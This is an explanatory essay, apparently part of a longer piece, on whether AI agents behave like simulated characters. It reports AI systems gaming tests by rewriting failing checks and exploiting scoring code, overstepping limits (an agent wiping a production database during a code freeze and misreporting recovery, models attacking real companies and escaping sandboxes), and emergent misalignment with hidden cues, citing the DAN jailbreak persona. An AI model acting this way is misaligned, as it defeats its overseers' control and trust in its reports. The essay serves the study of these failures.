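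*Simulators* describes a predictor that surpassed its training examples. The Decision Transformer, a network that predicts moves, learned from records of random play, yet it could match the best systems of its kind when given a high-scoring game to continue.

But being able to do a task doesn't guarantee doing it reliably. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who can guess which mistakes a person will make, and who makes them when she plays that person. A base model could likewise write wrong answers on the worksheet of sums described earlier, even if it can do the sums. To get its best work, developers have to make it continue the text as someone who gets sums right, or reward right answers directly.

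### Blazers and paperclips

If agents act like characters, their behaviour should change with cues about who is speaking and what kind of story it is. Training an agent to have one trait should also give it other traits that usually go with that one in people or in fiction.

Some odd behaviour fits the first of these predictions. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop. We wouldn't expect an imperfect problem solver to make either claim, but a model imitating people in its training text might, because most people who write about making deliveries or using their laptops can do those things. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing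 its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded that goal.

Supporters of the idea chose these anecdotes, which don't show how common such behaviour is. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested cues more systematically. It put eight examples of reckless financial or sports advice in the prompt, then asked questions on unrelated subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 both sometimes gave harmful answers, but the effect depended on whether the prompt presented the examples as text to be continued. This fits the simulator view better than the idea that harmful content alone is enough to make a model give harmful answers.

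### Training on insecure code

Evidence for the second prediction comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained a security hole the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards, on subjects unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice, and lied. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when the training code was secure, or when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code to use in teaching.

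In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found that the training data didn't have to be code. Wrong answers about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had the same effect. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

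In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer out of 240.

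The persona selection model explains this as an inference about what sort of character would write the training examples. A made-up calculation shows how the inference could work. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a helpful programmer leaves a security hole 2% of the time, and a malicious one 60% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 23%, and after two, to 90%. If the user had asked for the security hole, both programmers would be about equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay at about 1%.

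A simpler explanation, that any careless fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, can't fully explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as such erosion, but Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. This training supplied only a score and no text to imitate, so the bad character must have come from something already in the model. Its chain of thought sometimes included statements that it had a "bad boy" persona, or mentions of "AntiGPT" or "DAN", characters that users invented to get round ChatGPT's rules.

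### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into features, much like the transcoders in the section on planning. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's next-token training. They then compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad fine-tuning and, from 2.1 million features, picked 1,000 whose activity had risen. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most affected its misbehaviour.

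The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

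This is better evidence than the behaviour alone, because it connects the misbehaviour to something the model learned from text about characters. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning did. Features picked at random had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features the team selected as likely causes produced any misalignment, so a plausible label is weak evidence of what a feature does.

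Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and replies that a language model wrote from the same material did, so villainous content alone is evidently not enough. One explanation that fits the character view is that a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a story about a villain isn't. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the request-and-reply structure and the model-written phrasing may both matter, but they don't establish how much each contributes.

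### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training examples matter because of what they imply about the Assistant, developers could change the implication without changing the examples. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, whereas a child praised for actually bullying others learns to bully.

Two teams published this method in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put a sentence asking for the unwanted trait before training examples, and left it out when they tested the model. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the training data,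 the model reliably answered in French.

For insecure code, the sentence was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the training data included it, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. A prompt that said only that the model writes code for users, and is otherwise helpful, honest and harmless, didn't reduce the misbehavior.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task as intended. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that gave the right result only for the one test shown in the problem. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally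 protected better during training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases, but the pattern did not hold in a fifth, where none of the prompts elicited any cheating beforehand. Changing one word could also make a large difference, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Inoculation is weaker evidence for characters than it first appears, because it also worked on a habit that is hardly a character trait. Wichers and colleagues used it on restaurant reviews, where the training data made a model give higher ratings whenever a review mentioned ambience. Telling the model to do this during training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that covers both this habit and behavior that looks like a character. If the prompt already makes the training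 text likely, the loss is low, so training changes the model less. This follows from the next-token objective whether or not the network represents a personality.

### The misbehaviour can return

Developers normally mix many kinds of training data, so a few bad examples would be diluted. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether dilution removes emergent misalignment or only hides it. In one experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but gave some when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea.

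| Fine-tuning | Cue added to the question | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | An instruction to write the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | The same | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
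| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The result in the last row revises Betley's original finding that training on insecure code did no harm if the user had asked for the code. In GPT-4o, though, training on the version where the user wanted the code for teaching still had almost no effect.

A company that tested the models in the middle rows with ordinary questions would think they were safe. A coding agent could be more likely to misbehave than a chatbot, because the code in its prompts would supply the cue. But Dubiński and colleagues tested answers to questions, not what agents do over a long task.

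Inoculated models also misbehaved when the cue returned. An earlier study trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual format as those facts, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model in which the inoculation had failed from the start.

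This looks like strong support for the idea that cues select a character, but in some cases the model seems to have linked the character to particular words, largely regardless of what the sentence means. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought Hitler back at a substantial rate, though someone who understood the instruction would do the opposite. So did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the cue, and negating the prompt often failed to stop the misbehaviour there too. Critics have in mind a simple sort of prediction, in which certain words tend to follow certain others, and that describes these cases better than an author writing a consistent character does.

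Training a model on its own answers, as outcome training does, reduced the problem for GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues trained it to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they restored that prompt after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if it had written them itself. Prompts that only resembled the original had no effect when GPT-4.1 had written its own training answers. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't reduce the problem.

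### Which character, and how often?

Thinking of a model as a character led researchers to look for, and find, effects that nobody thinking of it as a problem solver would have looked for. This view is much less useful for predicting which character will appear and how often it will misbehave, which someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know.

Rates of misaligned answers vary a great deal between similar experiments. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. The rate varied widely across the paper's 44 questions and was generally highest for those about safety and harm. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tried six combinations of a model and a bad dataset, and only one produced significant misalignment, at 18%. That paper attributes the low rates to ordinary chat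 data mixed into the training data.

The made-up calculation above suggests why the rates are so hard to predict. It assumed that only a malicious programmer often leaves security holes. Suppose the model also starts with a 5% probability that the Assistant is careless, and that careless programmers leave holes as often as malicious ones. Careless will then remain five times as likely as malicious no matter how many examples the model is given, so the probability of malice can never exceed 17%. That probability depends on which characters the model starts with and how likely each one is at the start, and nobody has a list of these.

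We can also find a character to fit almost any result afterwards. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. We could say that eccentrics in fiction are often villains, but if the model had stayed harmless, we could just as easily have said that they are usually nice. Tan and colleagues also got broad misalignment by training a model on examples of reward hacking. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it gave no misaligned answers to their main questions, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. We can't predict from this view whether a model trained to cheat will learn to act like a villain or just like a cheat.

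Models also make mistakes that no person would make, which is a problem for the view that an agent acts like a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but if every such mistake is explained as a failure to portray the character, none can count as evidence against the view. It also means that we can't predict from the character how often the model will fail to portray it.

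The character can at least be easy to change. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples removed nearly all the misalignment, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But the experiments with diluted data are a reason to be careful about calling such a model cured. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. It passed the standard questions, but with the Python cue, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned.

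### Does long reinforcement learning leave the character intact?

*Simulators* gives a reason to think a model has no goals of its own. During next-token training, a model never acts on its own output, so training can't reward it for the consequences. That reason doesn't apply to today's agents, which developers train by letting them act and rewarding the result. This training may produce a more capable character, or something that isn't a character at all.

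Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how the model relates to the Assistant. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims apart from the Assistant's. At the other, it is what AI researchers jokingly call a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

One reason to think the character survives post-training is that a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can meet most post-training objectives by adapting that ability, which is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. Features found in base models also mostly still work after post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Another study they cite found that models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their original training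 text, which suggests that later training mainly draws out existing abilities. Wang's experiment with o3-mini also supports this view, since the reasoning model that had learned from rewards alone described itself as a familiar sort of rogue.

However, reinforcement learning alone has taught networks that start from random numbers to play chess and Go better than any human. These networks had no human text to take characters from, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a character. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning can teach small language models to solve hard chess puzzles they couldn't solve before. In the comparison described in the first section, the gains from reinforcement learning didn't disappear when researchers gave the starting models more attempts.

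A coin-flip test at Anthropic shows that a trained assistant is no longer a pure predictor. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that heads would give Claude a task it likes and tails one it dislikes, stopped just before the result, and had the model complete the user's sentence. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it gave the higher probability to whichever side led to the preferred task, while the base model typically stayed near 50%, as a good simulator of coin flips would.

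This rules out the strictest version of the simulator view but doesn't show which of the others is right. The model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have leaked into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues think the evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. The persona view didn't seem to them to become less accurate during 2025, when companies greatly increased post-training, but they call this an intuition and report no measurement. They expect that much more reinforcement learning would give models more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character.

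How a model selects characters could matter even if nothing as strange as a shoggoth exists. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user would get a false denial even though neither character is dishonest. Someone checking the character's representations for signs of lying might find none.

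## Why do agents break instructions to finish a task?

An agent playing a reckless character might do harm that helps nobody. But agents also break instructions when doing so has an obvious use. For example, an agent told to fix a program without changing its tests may rewrite the test that keeps failing so that they all pass.

The phrase "next-token predictor" gives us little reason to expect agents to break instructions to finish a task. If a model only continued text, we might expect it to drift off the subject or give up when the work got hard, as people often do. Outcome training, which rewards a model for its results, is a more obvious possible cause.

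### How a reward for passing tests can teach cheating

Suppose developers are training a coding agent on a program with a bug. They instruct it to fix the program without changing the tests. A script runs the tests and gives one point if they all pass and none otherwise. The tests pass in 30% of the attempts where the agent tries to fix the program and in 95% of those where it alters the failing test. At first the agent alters the test in only 2% of its attempts, because instruction tuning has taught it to follow instructions.

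In 1,000 attempts, 980 are honest, and 294 of those pass. The other 20 alter the test, and 19 of those pass. Cheating therefore makes up 2% of the attempts but 6% of the successes. If each round of training makes the agent behave as it did in its successful attempts, it multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
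| Attempts that alter the test | 2% | 6% | 17% | 39% | 67% | 87% | 95% |

The score doesn't depend on the instruction, which affects only how often the agent cheats at the start of training. If a sterner instruction cut that rate from 2% to 0.02%, the agent would reach the same rates of cheating about four rounds later. A very rare cheat might also never come up during training, so training would never reward it. But if it comes up and earns a point, the agent may learn that it can ignore instructions of this kind.

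Real methods such as GRPO change the model more gradually, and the agent would also get better at honest fixes, reducing the advantage of cheating. Developers can also have the script check whether the tests have changed. In this example, the script would have to catch 68% of altered tests before cheating lost its advantage. For a bug the agent can fix only 5% of the time, it would have to catch about 95%. If nobody can fix the bug, an honest attempt and an honest report of failure both score zero, so any undetected cheat scores higher. Question-and-answer tests that give no points for "I don't know" encourage guessing for the same reason.

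Rewards can also create habits that nobody intended and that serve no purpose. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI, where a reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those answers, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

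### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test by cheating or by finding an unusual solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in standard coding problems so that they contradict the written description. An agent that follows the description will fail, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger ones generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the problems in one set, where each problem had a test with one wrong expected value.

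Stronger models may cheat more because they are better at finding ways to do it, or because their developers gave them more outcome training. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations.

Models also cheat on tasks that have an honest solution. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could read the scoring code, but in less than 1% of attempts at a larger, more general set. The models disavowed cheating strategies when METR asked about them, so misunderstanding what users want doesn't explain the behaviour.

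Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. In one comparison that MIRI reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt. When the prompt told it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%. The increase could be chance, but the instruction didn't solve the problem. We would expect this if training had rewarded the model for results regardless of its instructions.

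### The Replit database

The best-known case of an agent ignoring an instruction happened in ordinary use in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, it also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back. When asked to explain its actions, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty.

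Wiping the database didn't bring Lemkin's app any closer to being finished, so this is a weaker example of putting the task first than it seems. The agent may have taken the empty results as a sign that the database needed rebuilding, or the instruction may have had little influence so late in a long session. Nobody has published an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

The agent's own account doesn't help explain the deletion either. After the event, it told an angry user that it had "panicked". Next-token prediction explains this apology better than it explains the deletion, because a person in the agent's position might well have written the same thing.

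Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones. Separating them protects customers' data whatever caused the agent's mistake.

### Evidence that the target was real

Anthropic has studied its own models' incidents in much more detail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

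When Anthropic reported three of these cases in July, it mostly blamed the configuration mistake, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote, and it described two faults: "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", or continuing a task even when that could do harm.

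The clearest evidence of bias comes from an unreleased research model. During its run, the model interpreted 31% of its findings as evidence that the internet connection was real. When Anthropic showed the same findings one at a time to a fresh copy, the copy interpreted 66% of them that way.

The fresh copy had no task to finish, which may be why it read the evidence more fairly. But it also hadn't seen a long transcript full of claims about a simulation, and a model that continues text might keep making such claims because they are already there. Anthropic's other experiments support both explanations. The original model eventually recognised that its target was a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It stopped every time when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they started it with a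 statement that the internet was simulated.

However, when the researchers showed the model only unmistakable evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the real targets alone but always looked for simulated ones instead of ending the task. When they gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its original target was down. So the model would stop if its instructions gave it an acceptable way to do so.

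Claude Mythos 5 is the most worrying of the four. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Like the research model, it kept writing that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic edited the transcript to make the environment look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm and carried on anyway. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Its actions evidently didn't depend much on its stated belief that it was in a simulation.

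Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, and assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had almost the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic replayed this part of the run with different additions to the transcript:

| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
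| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

So Opus 4.7 did obey a clear prohibition. The original prompt contained none, and its mistake was never to check whether it had permission.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was not overly eager to finish. It accidentally made its practice machine unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so was broken. It then broke into a stranger's system that it mistook for part of the exercise.

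These four cases came from a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts, but the rate was much higher in a separate set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Both sets of incidents come from exercises that told a model to break into something, with the usual safeguards off, so neither rate applies to an agent doing routine work such as updating a spreadsheet. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports some kinds of flagged action in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

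### Models with the same description and very different rates

Models that are all described as next-token predictors break rules at different rates, so that description doesn't explain why agents break them. Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files and networks an agent can reach. It weakens these sandboxes on purpose and leaves something useful outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

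The table compares these results with those of other tests, including several from Anthropic's September assessment and an OpenAI test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks.

| What the test counted | Model with a high rate | Model with a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Trying to leave a simulated sandbox during ordinary technical work | Mythos 5: 59% | Mythos 5.1: 0% |
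| A severely harmful act in a simulated security exercise | Mythos 5: 82% | Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Going beyond the authorised targets | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Attacking a simulated outside company | Opus 4.8, trained to reward hack: 38% | Ordinary Opus 4.8: 0% |

All these models produce one token at a time, and all began with next-token training, so calling them next-token predictors can't explain why one model does so much worse than the other in the same row.

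The improvement is narrower than the first row suggests, and is mostly in what the models do after reaching outside the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which describes the weakened-sandbox test, reports that recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) gives the rate at which models used something outside without any reasonable grounds to think it was allowed. By this apparently stricter count, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

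Clear rules also reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox in this test. Attempts fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Asking a 2025 model to use only intended methods worked far less well. The models in this test are newer, but the instruction is also more useful because it tells the agent what to do when it gets stuck.

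Newer models might also score better because they recognise the test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. It isn't clear whether such suspicion raises or lowers scores. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave unusually well, but in the simulated security exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that its surroundings were fake.

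OpenAI's fall from 48% to 0% also comes from a test designed to tempt models. The improvement was much smaller when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that rewards can cause this behaviour. It compares two versions of Opus 4.8, one of which Anthropic trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In the test, a model could complete its task only by attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The version trained in those environments did this in 38% of runs, while the ordinary version and the seven other Claude models tested never did. Anthropic deliberately made the attack easy, so the test measured willingness rather than skill. The result shows that rewarding cheating can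 lead a model to attack an outside company, but not that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic looked in its training for a single cause of the actual incidents and didn't find one.

### Could agents have learned this from people?

A model might break rules to get a result, and explain away evidence that it should stop, because both behaviours are common in its training text, even if it was never rewarded for either. Programmers joke about deleting a failing test, and accounts of hacking competitions celebrate solutions that the organisers never thought of. Someone who thinks of an agent as a character would add that an impossible task in a hacking contest strongly suggests a character who bends the rules.

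Anthropic's training records give this view some support. The company found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but this reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. If the rewards had been reinforcing it, we would expect it to have become more common. Anthropic also found that adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning, which fits either view.

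Both views may be partly right. In the coding agent example, the agent altered the test in 2% of attempts before it received any reward, most likely because it had learned to do so from text written by people. The reward then raised the rate to 95%. Someone who looked only at the finished agent might conclude that it had simply copied an ordinary human trick, and miss the effect of the reward.

Developers could measure how much training text and rewards each contribute to cheating by giving a model the same impossible tasks at many points during its outcome training. If cheating comes mainly from text, it should be common at the start and stay about as common. If it comes mainly from rewards, it should increase, and increase faster in a copy of the model whose training environments have flaws it can exploit. Developers could also remove accounts of cheating from the original training text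 and keep the reinforcement learning the same. Another test would offer a cheat that no person has written about, perhaps in an invented programming language. A model that learned to use it only after being rewarded for it couldn't have copied it from anyone, although it might still have picked up the general idea of cheating from people.

Comparisons between released models can't replace these experiments, because companies change many things at once. OpenAI, for example, says GPT-6 Astra behaves better because of changes ranging from the mix of text in its pre-training data to how its reinforcement learning was graded.

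## How reliable are agents when measured?

Most of the tests in the previous section tempted agents to break rules. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds also needs to know how it does on ordinary requests, including whether it would treat the same customer the same way tomorrow and whether it would notice its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

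### Twelve measurements

The team used two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the test with simulated airline customers, a program checks whether the bookings database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26. GAIA has 165 questions with short answers, which agents find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right.

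The team ran each task several times unchanged, then again with reworded instructions, with faults in the tools, and with the tools' data in altered formats. When an agent finished, the team asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check the transcripts for broken rules.

This produced twelve scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. The team's online dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), has pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with their scores on the 26 airline tasks:

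| | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency: same outcome | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistency: same mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Consistency: same order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Consistency: same cost and time | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness: reworded requests | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
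| Robustness: tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness: altered formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Predictability: calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Predictability: discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Predictability: Brier score | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety: share of runs with no broken rule | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety: mildness of the violations | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

These models differ in size as well as age, since Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024.

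### The same task, run again

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when success is a coin flip. The outcome score for a task is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The average score across all tasks is 1 for the steady agent from the first section and 0.36 for the erratic one, though both succeed 80% of the time.

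The team's first version of this formula gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result, so an agent that succeeded in four of five attempts scored no better than one that succeeded half the time. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the scores here use the corrected formula.

Using few runs also makes agents look steadier than they are, because a few attempts can easily all turn out the same way by luck. The paper describes five runs per task, which would give the erratic agent an average score of 0.49 instead of 0.36. The dashboard's airline figures fit three runs better, since each accuracy is a multiple of 1/78 and 78 is three times 26. Over three runs, the erratic agent would average 0.57.

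The consistency score counts repeated failure as highly as repeated success. Assuming three runs per task, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19, which is little change in two years. But Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only 16 of its 78 runs, so it must have failed at least 16 of the tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 must have solved at least 18 every time. This scoring helps explain why small models often scored as well as large ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that a larger model can do a task in more ways and so varies more.

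GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on open-ended work. Its outcome score on the dashboard's GAIA page is 0.60, which means its runs disagreed on at least 40% of the questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released four weeks later, scored 0.84, so its runs disagreed on at most about a quarter.

An agent's results can vary even without random sampling of tokens, which is the cause that the output reading of "next-token predictor" would lead us to expect. The team tried to remove this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. Results still varied, partly because of how the companies' computers do arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 on an ordinary computer, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first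 gives 0.6. A server may add a model's numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and every later step of the task can then go differently.

This explains only part of the variation. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so the team left it at the default, and the models may have sampled at random as usual. Web pages can also change between runs. The study doesn't separate these causes, so we can't tell how much more consistent an agent would be if its provider fixed the arithmetic.

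### What varies between runs

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Suppose an airline agent looks up the booking, searches for flights, reads the policy and makes the change. In another run it reads the policy first and then does the rest in the same order. The two runs score 1 for their mix of actions, which is identical, and 0.5 for order, because turning one list of actions into the other takes two edits and each list has four items.

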